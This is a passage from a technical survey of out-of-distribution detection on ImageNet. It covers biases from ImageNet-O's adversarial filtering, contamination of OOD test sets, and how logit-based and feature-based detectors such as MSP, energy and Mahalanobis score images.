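The candidates came from ImageNet-21K. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it because its photographs were collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K's, so they expected the images to differ in subject and little else. They removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. Their detector used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and they kept the images with a high MSP, which it would wrongly accept. Graduate students who had memorized the class names then selected 2,000 clear images by hand.

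The hand check matters because a photograph with some other label may also show an ImageNet object. If the network confidently recognizes that object, the filter keeps the photograph even though the network is right. Despite the check, Bitterwolf and colleagues found such objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they sampled.

For ID images, Hendrycks and colleagues used the validation photographs of 200 of the 1,000 classes, including triceratops, bagel and golf ball, chosen to cover most of ImageNet's broad categories. They compared each network's scores on these photographs with its scores on the 2,000 OOD images. Some ImageNet-O images look like one of the classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus that resembles a triceratops. Others come from categories like "photosphere" (the visible surface of the sun) and "verdigris" (the green film on old copper), which are hard to connect with any of the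 1,000.

Adversarial filtering can be extremely selective. For the dragonflies in ImageNet-A, a companion set of hard photographs of ImageNet's own classes, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures. Removing those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly left 8,925. A limit on repeated mistakes cut these to 1,452, from which they chose 80 by hand, about one in a thousand of the original pictures. Earlier projects that used adversarial filtering on text removed only the easiest examples, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also removed those of medium difficulty.

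They graded detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. A detector that scores at random has a precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is 16.67% with 2,000 OOD images and 10,000 ID images.

| Network, with MSP as the detector | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
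|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.20% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.86% |
| Res2Net-152, a larger convolutional network | 23.90% |
| DeiT-small, a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base, a larger version | 24.8% |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but it still matters that the ResNet-50 that scored 16.20% is not the network used to filter the images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new one, and it still did slightly worse than chance.

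### What the filter does to a comparison

Adversarial filtering affects detectors unequally. In an invented example, detectors A and B each wrongly accept 200 of the 1,000 OOD images in a pool, so they perform equally well on it. A researcher then makes a hard test set by keeping only the 200 images that A accepted.

| How B's errors relate to A's | Images B accepts, out of 200 | A's FPR | B's FPR |
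|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| B shares 60% of A's errors | 120 | 100% | 60% |
| Identical | 200 | 100% | 100% |

A now accepts everything. B accepts 20% if its errors are independent of A's and 60% if it shares 60% of them, so it looks much better than A although neither detector has changed. Filtering with B instead would have reversed the ranking. In general, B's error rate on the filtered images is

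$$P(B \text{ accepts} \mid A \text{ accepts}) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B \text{ both accept})}{P(A \text{ accepts})}$$

and B's error rate on the whole pool does not determine it. A third detector that wrongly accepts 30% of the pool, independently of A, would accept 30% of the filtered images. It would appear far better than A while being worse on the pool.

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, and ResNet-50 did worst. They call the set "strongly biased" because its images were selected to be hard for ResNet-50 with maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the detection score.

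In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, however, ResNet-18 did worse than ResNet-50. The results may differ because Galil and colleagues used a publicly available ResNet-50, possibly the same network that did the filtering, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues retrained theirs. If so, part of the penalty is specific to one set of weights, and part applies to older convolutional networks in general.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods and found that the training method strongly affected how well each of 21 detectors worked. Some methods that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for ID and OOD images overlap more. A filter that used one of those networks would probably have kept different photographs.

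ImageNet-O's filter used MSP, so on the filtering network MSP is at a disadvantage to any detector that makes different mistakes. A detector that uses the same logits may not differ enough to benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the largest logit in place of the largest probability on more than ten networks, and it did slightly worse than MSP. On DenseNet-121, for example, its AUPR was 15.8%, compared with 16.1% for MSP. Detectors that use the features can differ more from MSP, which may be one reason why ImageNet-O had the widest gap between the best and the average detector in Wang and colleagues' comparison on BiT.

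Galil and colleagues address this by building a separate test for each combination of network and detector. They start with ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K and average the detector's score over 150 images of each class. They sort the classes by this average and take groups of 1,000 neighboring classes at eleven levels of difficulty. The test uses 50 other images from each class, so no test image was chosen because the detector got it wrong. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance for all 525 networks.

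This removes the disadvantage to the detector used as the filter, since every detector is tested on the classes that are hardest for it. But two detectors at the same level are now tested on different images. Their scores measure how well each handles its own hardest classes, not which would make fewer mistakes on a shared stream of photographs.

### How far a ViT shares a ResNet-50's errors

ImageNet-O is still used with networks very different from the ResNet-50 used to select its images. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used it alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD to test detectors on CLIP with a ViT image encoder. How hard ImageNet-O is for the ViT depends on how much the ViT's errors overlap with the ResNet-50's. The set would be as hard for the ViT as for the ResNet-50 if both networks made the same errors,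 and no harder for the ViT than the unfiltered pool if their errors were unrelated.

Early results suggest that vision transformers share many of ResNet-50's errors. DeiT-base reached an AUPR of 24.8%, not far above the 16.67% of random scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that their images also fool vision transformers. But these results cover only the filtered images. Without the ViT's score on the whole pool, we cannot distinguish errors it shares with ResNet-50 from errors it would make on any photographs from ImageNet-21K. The small advantage over ResNet-50 is not specific to transformers, since the convolutional Res2Net-152 did almost as well as DeiT-base.

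NINCO allows a more direct comparison, because nobody chose its images by running a detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues published the FPR on each of NINCO's 64 classes for a ViT and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With MSP, the ViT accepted more than 80% of the images in 13 classes. ConvNeXt accepted an average of 79% on those 13 classes, compared with 47% over all 64. So the two kinds of network tend to fail on the same classes. This does not show that they fail on the same photographs, and neither network is a ResNet-50.

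Whether networks are fooled by the same images also depends on the detector. The Mahalanobis detector scores an image by how far its features are from the nearest class average. It accepted 8% of pictures of the long-tailed silverfish, an insect, with the ViT and 92% with ConvNeXt. Knowing that an image fools MSP on one network therefore gives little idea of what a feature-based detector will do on another.

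The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet class, except for a black line across its hind wings. Galil and colleagues report that all the networks they studied labeled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. This agreement shows that certain mistakes come from the images themselves and not from a weakness of one architecture. It does not prove that every network was confident, because a classifier has to give some label and "monarch" is the obvious one.

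A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have been trained on the ImageNet-O photographs, under their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues advised testing only networks trained on the 1,000 classes, and warned that the set becomes trivial otherwise. In their own test, however, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's AUPR only from 16.20% to 21.86%. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar advantage on NINCO by comparing the classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K with those that do not, and found no substantial difference. An advantage is harder to rule out on ImageNet-O, because the overlap there includes the photographs as well as the classes.

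A ViT's lead over a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O is weak evidence that the ViT is better at detection in general, because the images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50. Comparing two detectors on the same ViT is safer, since the ViT wasn't used to choose the images, but MSP may still be at some disadvantage if its errors transfer between networks more than those of feature-based detectors do.

Photographs can be hard without being chosen from one network's failures. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are hard because a person once accepted each of them as an example of an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on them, from a ResNet-50 to very large ViTs, using the best of 21 detectors for each. The FPR95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%, and ResNet-50 was the worst, although no ResNet-50 was used to select the images.

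### Patterns bred to fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images to fool AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier for ImageNet, instead of searching for existing images that it misclassified. Their evolutionary algorithm stores the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step it picks a stored image and alters it at random. If AlexNet gives the altered image a higher probability for some class than it gives the image stored for that class, the altered image replaces the stored one.

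"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes an evolutionary algorithm that alters images in two ways. The first changes pixels separately and produces images like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the algorithm had found static that AlexNet labeled with at least 99% confidence. The second uses a small network to compute each pixel's color from its position, which produces regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs. The paper also tests gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen class and adjusts the pixels accordingly. This method reached 99.99% confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognizable.

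The regular patterns often contain some of the features that distinguish a class. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a few such features can be enough for a network to assign the class if it has learned only to tell its classes apart.

A pattern bred on one network sometimes fools another. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterns on average, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, labels matched for 17.3% of the patterns bred on AlexNet and 20.7% of those bred on GoogLeNet, far more than the 0.1% expected from random guesses among 1,000 classes. Still, label agreement can greatly overstate how many errors two detectors share,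 because an image fools a detector only if the confidence is also high.

Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of the patterns to ImageNet as a 1,001st class and retrained the network. The median confidence on new patterns evolved against the retrained network fell to 11.7%. But this network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator to the new class. It had learned to recognize the generator's style, which would not help with other strange images.

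### NINCO's synthetic tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 synthetic tests to NINCO that involve no search for a network's weak points. Each follows a fixed recipe for images that any good detector should flag:

- four tests of plain color: black, white, shades of grey, and a single random color
- four of stripes or bands
- three of random noise, and three of smoothed noise
- two of ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled, one of them blurred afterwards
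- one of irregular blobs

Each test has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet samples. Some of these inputs could easily occur in practice, such as when a camera fails or something covers the lens. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately from the average FPR on photographs, because a total failure on black images would hardly change an average over many kinds of image.

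The table gives the FPR for three detectors on five of the tests. The ViM detector combines features and logits. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Random color | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ViT | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
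| ConvNeXt | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |

On the ViT, ViM accepts every white image, while MSP and Mahalanobis accept none. On ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepts every black image. ConvNeXt's features for a black image are therefore about as close to some class average as those of many real photographs.

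All 400 black images become the same input after resizing, so the detector accepts all of them or none, and the result can only be 0% or 100%. The same is true for white. A failure on black is therefore a single mistake, but it would recur every time the lens was covered. The random-color test can miss this mistake because few random colors are close to black, white or grey.

ViM, Mahalanobis and a variant called relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Two detectors that use only the angle between an image's features and the class averages failed more than one test on just 7. Mahalanobis's results also depend heavily on the network, since it passed all 17 tests on the ViT in the table.

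Krumpl and colleagues included NINCO's synthetic tests in their study of 56 ResNet-50s. Results varied more between detectors and networks on these tests, and on pictures of digits and clothing, than on the difficult near-OOD photographs, even though the synthetic images, digits and clothing look easy to a person.

### Close in meaning, hard for one model, visually strange

The ViT's results do not fit a single scale on which strange OOD images are easy to detect and familiar ones are hard. The table compares three NINCO classes with the white images. The third class, *M. wesenbergii*, is a cyanobacterium, and ImageNet-1K has no class for bacteria.

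| Images | Close in meaning to an ImageNet class? | MSP accepts | Mahalanobis accepts | ViM accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Yes, sea lion | 100% | 97.8% | 75.8% |
| Windsor chair | Yes, other kinds of chair | 97.2% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| *M. wesenbergii* | No | 97.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Plain white | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |

How hard an image is to detect depends on the image, the network and the detector, whereas the closeness in meaning between two classes is the same for every network. Fur seals and Windsor chairs are both close to an ImageNet class, yet Mahalanobis misses almost all the seals and catches most of the chairs. It accepts 15.5% of the chairs on the ViT but 97.2% on ConvNeXt. The cyanobacterium is almost impossible for MSP to detect and easy for the other two detectors.

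Visual strangeness depends on how an image looks, regardless of what it shows. A white rectangle is about as unlike a photograph as an image can be, yet ViM accepts all white rectangles as in-distribution. ImageNet-O selects images directly only for their difficulty for a ResNet-50 with MSP. It can therefore include both a Tyrannosaurus, which is close to an ImageNet class, and a patch of verdigris, which is not, and a detector's score on the whole set does not show which of them it missed.

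A network can distinguish two classes even when a detector has difficulty separating them. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the fur seal photographs on a ViT trained to classify all the ImageNet-21K classes, including fur seal. It labeled 92% correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

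## ImageNet objects inside OOD test sets

When a detector accepts an image from an OOD test set as in-distribution, the test counts a false positive, even if the image shows an ImageNet object and the detector was right to accept it. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how common images of ImageNet objects are by inspecting 400 random images from each of the main OOD sets by eye. Their share of a set is called its contamination.

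| Test set | Contamination |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| The ImageNet-21K classes of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, a share near 50% has a sampling margin of about five points either way, so either Places or Species could be the more contaminated. Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear images out of the count. These were most common in Places, at 6.7% of the sample. Counting them all as OOD would put contamination in Places at about 55.5%, and counting them all as ID would put it at about 62.2%, so they hardly affect the result.

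### Overlapping labels and stray objects

Some contamination comes from whole categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. Places has the categories "hayfield" and "cornfield", and ImageNet-1K has classes for hay and corn. Most pictures in the "underwater" category of Places show a coral reef or a scuba diver, which are also ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination, and dropping the affected categories removes it.

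Sets drawn from ImageNet-21K have this problem because both ImageNet collections take their classes from several levels of the WordNet hierarchy. Removing the 1,000 training classes by name can leave a narrower class behind, such as "rainbow lorikeet" when "lorikeet" is a training class. The hierarchy also omits some overlaps. WordNet does not place "police dog" above or below any breed, although most pictures under that label show German shepherds.

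The other kind, incidental contamination, occurs when an image from a category outside the 1,000 classes also shows an object from one of them. A picture of a table knife may also show a plate, and many of the pictures labeled "striped" in Textures show a zebra. Finding these objects requires inspecting the images individually.

Textures allows a rough estimate of how much each kind contributes to the contamination. The four patterns that Wang and colleagues removed, such as "honeycombed", contain 480 of its 5,640 images, or 8.5%. Even if all 480 show an ImageNet object, they account for only a third of the contaminated images, which make up 25.6% of the dataset. Most of the other contamination is probably incidental, since it affects about a fifth of the remaining images.

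Stray objects are this common because the 1,000 classes include many everyday objects. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the validation photographs they relabeled for ReImageNet. One picture labeled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a cellular telephone, a window shade and several items of clothing, all of them ImageNet classes. Photographs of something outside the 1,000 classes will often contain such objects too.

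### How a correct answer lowers the score

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare a ViT with the weaker ResNet-50 on contaminated images, using MSP as the detector. One image shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognizes the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, with confidence above the threshold, and this counts as an error because the image is labeled OOD. ResNet-50 labels the image "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is below the threshold, so the image is flagged as OOD and the result counts as correct.

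The effect on a whole test set depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the contaminated share, $f$ the share of true OOD images that the detector accepts, and $a$ the share of contaminated images that it accepts. The false positive rate that the test reports is

$$\text{observed FPR} = (1-p)f + pa$$

Only $f$ measures errors, but a high $a$, which is desirable, also raises the reported rate. In an invented example, two detectors are tested on a set as contaminated as Places, with $p = 0.595$.

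| | True OOD images accepted ($f$) | Contaminated images accepted ($a$) | Observed FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20% | 90% | 61.7% |
| Detector B | 30% | 50% | 41.9% |

Detector A is better on both kinds of image. It lets through fewer OOD images and recognizes more ImageNet objects, but its reported rate is almost 20 points worse. In general, a detector with the lower $f$ will appear to be worse when

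$$p\,(a_A - a_B) > (1-p)(f_B - f_A)$$

For these two detectors, the sides are equal at $p = 0.20$, which is almost exactly the contamination of ImageNet-O. Both would score 34% there. On the iNaturalist plants, where $p = 0.025$, A would score 21.8% and B 30.5%, both close to their true values.

Contamination also limits what any detector can achieve. A detector that perfectly separated true OOD images from ID photographs, but scored contaminated images like ordinary ID photographs, would still have an FPR95 of 56.5% on Places. Its AUROC would be about 70%, because a random ID photograph would score higher than a contaminated image only half the time.

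Some contaminated images contain ImageNet objects so small or hidden that current networks miss them. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue for removing these images too, because a future network that recognizes the objects would otherwise get a worse score for doing so.

### What cleaning changes

Bitterwolf and colleagues scored a ViT on all the sampled images and then on only those they had confirmed as OOD. The table gives the results for the two most contaminated sets. Its last column is an estimate of $a$, calculated from the two measured rates and the contamination with the formula. The estimate is approximate because the full sample includes the unclear images.

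| Set | Detector | FPR, full sample | FPR, cleaned | Fall in points | Implied $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% | 25.6 | 85% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% | 33.2 | 75% |
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 19.6 | 73% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 26.3 | 76% |

On Places, the two detectors were 1.2 points apart before cleaning, and Mahalanobis led by 7.9 points afterwards. On Species, cleaning increased its lead from 16.7 to 24.4 points.

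The last column shows that Mahalanobis accepted fewer of the contaminated Species images than MSP did, so its larger gain from cleaning, at least on that dataset, does not seem to come from having been penalized for recognizing more ImageNet objects. The fall in FPR equals $p(a-f)$, so a detector can also gain a lot from cleaning because it accepts few true OOD images. When two detectors have the same $a$, contamination multiplies the difference between their FPRs by $1-p$ and does not change their order. On Places, a real difference of ten points would appear as four.

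Cleaning lowers the FPR much less when contamination is low or the detector accepts most of the images anyway. For the same ViT with MSP, the FPR fell from 15.2% to 14.1% on the iNaturalist plants and from 67.8% to 62.8% on ImageNet-O.

Contamination can still affect which detector ranks first. With a ViT that takes larger input images, ViM had the lowest average FPR on the older, contaminated sets. On the cleaned samples, ViM and Mahalanobis tied at 22.4%.

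NNGuide's lead on Places with EVA02-L is hard to interpret for the same reason. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured its FPR95 at 25.3% on the full, uncleaned set. If 59.5% of the images show an ImageNet object, $a$ is at most 43% by the formula, even if NNGuide accepted no true OOD images. So NNGuide probably flagged more than half of the images it should have accepted. The score doesn't show whether its lead comes from catching more OOD images than the other detectors or from wrongly flagging more ImageNet objects.

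Contamination also does not always hurt the stronger network's results more. EVA02-L is a more accurate classifier than the ViT in the table, but with NNGuide it accepted far fewer of the contaminated images. This may be partly because NNGuide was chosen for having the lowest reported FPR among 21 detectors, which favors detectors that reject contaminated images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected the older sets and published the 2,715 images that passed. They recommend reporting results on these images alongside results on the original sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled the images into one test, and the best detector on it with EVA02-L was Mahalanobis++, with an FPR95 of 12.2%. The pool is convenient, but it mixes textures, scenes and species in proportions that depend on how many images of each passed.

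### OOD images among the ID photographs

The opposite error occurs when a photograph in ImageNet's validation set shows none of the 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, but most of the mislabeled photographs show another ImageNet class and so are still ID. For example, a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which is also an ImageNet class. In 3.8% of photographs, however, the annotators found no ImageNet object. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reported a share of about 5% in an earlier relabeling of 625 classes.

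Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined the 2,597 unassigned photographs, 5.2% of the validation set, for Fi-ImageNet-1k. The 3.8% corresponds to 1,886 photographs. The two counts probably come from different stages of the work, since Volkov and colleagues describe a second round of checking as still in progress. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed 655 photographs as OOD, which is 1.3% of the validation set. The share would be 3.3% if every ambiguous photograph were also OOD.

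These shares are much smaller than the 59.5% in Places, but they still matter because the FPR95 threshold is set to reject only the lowest-scoring 5% of the ID photographs, or 2,500 of the 50,000. A good detector gives low scores to the OOD photographs hidden in the ID set, so they make up some of those 2,500. The threshold is then lower than the one that would accept 95% of the real ID photographs, and more OOD images pass it on every test set.

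A perfect detector would include all 655 confirmed OOD photographs among the 2,500 it rejects. It would then reject only 1,845 real ID photographs, so the supposed 95% threshold would accept 96.3% of the real ID photographs. On EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors flags only 35% of the 655, or about 230, which would raise the true acceptance rate from 95% to about 95.4%. The error is small today and will grow as detectors improve. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid it by leaving these photographs out of their ID set.

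ReImageNet covers only the validation set. Nobody has checked the training photographs in the same way, so a network may have learned a class partly from pictures of something else. An object that counts as OOD because it fits none of the class names could then resemble training photographs labeled with one of those names.

### Where annotators disagree

How much contamination an audit finds depends on how hard the annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked their team to label every visible ImageNet object. The annotators found objects a few dozen pixels across, which they could identify only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. One photograph of a fountain contained a T-shirt and a sock. Because the labels depended on each annotator's persistence, the team limited them to objects that a person notices on first viewing. Earlier relabeling projects found several classes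 in between 11.0% and 21.6% of the validation photographs, compared with 33.3% in ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the exhaustive labeling they began with.

A photograph might show a statue from outside the 1,000 classes and, far behind it, someone wearing barely visible socks. Under the object-based definition, the photograph is ID, so a detector that flags it makes a mistake. Under ReImageNet's revised rule, the socks do not count, and they may disappear entirely when a classifier shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels on a side. It is fairest to leave such a photograph out of both the ID and OOD test sets, because we learn little about a detector from whether it flags the photograph.

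A toy, drawing or reflection of an object may or may not count as an example of the object's class. ReImageNet's annotators label a toy gun as a gun and mark it "rendition", and they label a television seen in a barbershop mirror as a television and mark it "reflection". Someone building an OOD set could use these marks to exclude such cases or report them separately.

Other disputes are about what a class means. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) calls for ImageNet and WordNet to be developed together because so many class definitions are unclear. Even a clear definition may not be enough to identify what a photograph shows. The horned viper and the sidewinder evolved separately but look almost identical to a non-expert, and the annotators identified the snake in one photograph only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If one of the two species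 were outside ImageNet-1K, deciding whether the photograph was OOD would require information that most viewers could not get from the image.

Adding a model to the annotation team helps with some of these cases. When Volkov and colleagues' trained annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time and otherwise kept their own. The researchers warn, however, that seeing a model's suggestions may nudge annotators toward its labels. In an OOD audit, annotators could then be more likely to overlook an ImageNet object that the model also missed, which would make the set seem less contaminated than it is.

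## How detectors score an image with a vision transformer

When a ViT-Base classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes processes a photograph of a Windsor chair, one of the NINCO classes, it summarises the photograph in its class token, a vector $\phi$ of 768 features. The final layer turns the features into logits, $z = W\phi + b$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p$.

Rozumnyi and colleagues group their 21 detectors by which values along this path they use. Some use only the logits or probabilities, some use only the features, and some combine features with logits. A fourth group changes the features or the final layer's weights, then scores the resulting logits. The choice matters for Windsor chairs. On a ViT, MSP misses most of them, but the Mahalanobis distance detects them.

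### Scores from the logits

Three common detectors need nothing but the logits:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_c z_c, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) relies on the network giving its top class a lower probability on OOD images than on in-distribution ones. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, so in a two-class network, logits of 9 and 2 give the same MSP as logits of 2 and −5. MSP should miss any OOD image for which one class has a much higher logit than the rest, as "sea lion" does for a fur seal.

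The maximum logit keeps the overall level of the logits, so it gives those two images scores of 9 and 2. It relies on familiar objects producing a higher top logit than unfamiliar ones. It should miss an OOD image that has strong features of one ImageNet class, even if many of its other features don't fit that class. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the maximum logit did better than MSP on average with a ViT, but the gain came mainly from the easier classes, and the two were about equal on the hardest ones.

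Energy combines the logits of all the classes. It exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. The two are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest, but they can differ a lot when many classes get moderate logits. If all 1,000 logits are 3, the energy is 9.9 and MSP is only 0.1%. If one logit is 9 and the others are 0, the energy is lower, at 9.1, but MSP is 89%. Energy should therefore miss out-of-distribution images that slightly resemble many classes.

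The three scores are linked by $\log s_{\text{MSP}} = s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{energy}}$. The max-logit and energy scores depend on the overall level of the logits, which MSP discards. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly raise this level for ID images. Whether the level is informative therefore depends on how training turned out.

The FPR95 of MSP and energy can differ widely between two ViTs of the same size. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested a ViT with 84.5% accuracy, on which FPR95 averaged 46.5% for MSP and 33.7% for energy over the five OpenOOD v1.5 sets. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used a ViT with 81.1% accuracy, on which the figures were 63.8% for MSP and 88.5% for energy.

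### Scores from the features

To measure the distance to the nearest class average, the Mahalanobis detector first computes the mean of each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, using the $N$ training images, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi_i-\mu_c)(\phi_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(\phi-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)$$

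The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features of a class vary around its mean, and in which directions. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where images of the same class differ little. The detector treats each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, with the same shape for every class. The classes also have to share one matrix because a 768-by-768 covariance matrix has nearly 300,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate from the roughly 1,300 training photographs in a class. The detector is likely to miss OOD images that fall inside a class's cloud, as most fur seals do.

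Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a second distance, measured from a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ fitted to all the training images regardless of class:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = -\min_c\left[(\phi-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c) - (\phi-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi-\mu_0)\right]$$

Relative Mahalanobis is based on the idea that an image's deviation from ImageNet as a whole gives little information about its class and should not hide the smaller deviations that give more. The detector should therefore do worse on images that differ from ImageNet in this general way. Müller and Hein's averages over 44 networks fit that expectation. Relative Mahalanobis had a lower FPR95 than plain Mahalanobis on the near-OOD sets (58.8% against 62.5%) and a slightly higher one on the far-OOD sets (30.5% against 29.1%).

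The k-nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the $K$th closest training image:

$$s_{\text{kNN}} = -\left\lVert \frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert} - \frac{\phi_{(K)}}{\lVert\phi_{(K)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Müller and Hein set $K$ to 1,000, which is most of a class, so an image scores well only if it has many training images nearby. The detector weights all directions equally. Larger, harmless differences can therefore hide a deviation in a direction where ID images hardly vary, and the detector should miss OOD images that differ from ID images only in such directions.

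Cosine similarity compares the direction of the features with the direction of each class mean:

$$s_{\cos} = \max_c \frac{\mu_c^\top\phi}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

It identifies the class from the direction of the image's feature vector and ignores the vector's length, so it should miss an OOD image whose feature vector points in the direction of a known class but is far too long or too short.

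### Two images in opposite order

A hypothetical network with two features and two classes shows how these scores can contradict each other. The features of class A photographs are centered at (3, 0) and those of class B at (0, 3), both with a variance of 1 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance to a class's center. The final layer uses the first feature as the logit for A and the second as the logit for B.

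One OOD image has features (12, 5), far from both classes. Its logits are 12 and 5, and the gap of 7 gives an MSP of 99.9%. Its squared distance from the nearer mean is $9^2 + 5^2 = 106$. Another has features (1.5, 1.5), halfway between the class means. Its logits are equal, so its MSP is 50%, the lowest possible, but its squared distance from either mean is only $1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$.

| Score (higher means more likely ID) | Ordinary photograph of A, (3, 1) | Far image, (12, 5) | Image between the classes, (1.5, 1.5) |
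|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Maximum logit | 3 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Energy | 3.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 |
| Mahalanobis | −1 | −106 | −4.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.1 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

All three logit scores rank the far image above the ordinary photograph, and they rank the image between the classes last. Mahalanobis ranks the far image last by a wide margin. If the two classes are equally common, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID photographs is about 67% for MSP and −5.6 for Mahalanobis. At these thresholds, MSP accepts the far image and flags the image between the classes, and Mahalanobis does the reverse.

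Relative Mahalanobis and cosine similarity also use the features, but they agree with the logit-based scores and miss the far image. The Gaussian fitted to both classes together is centred at (1.5, 1.5), and its distance to the far image is 102.5. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts this from the distance to the nearest class, 106, which leaves only 3.5. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the far image's feature vector and compares only its direction, which is close to that of class A. A detector that uses the features can therefore catch images far from every class only if it keeps the part of the features that makes them far.

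### ViM

ViM uses information that the logits may not contain. It assumes that the features of ID images stay mostly within a limited set of directions, called the principal subspace, and that those of OOD images extend outside it.

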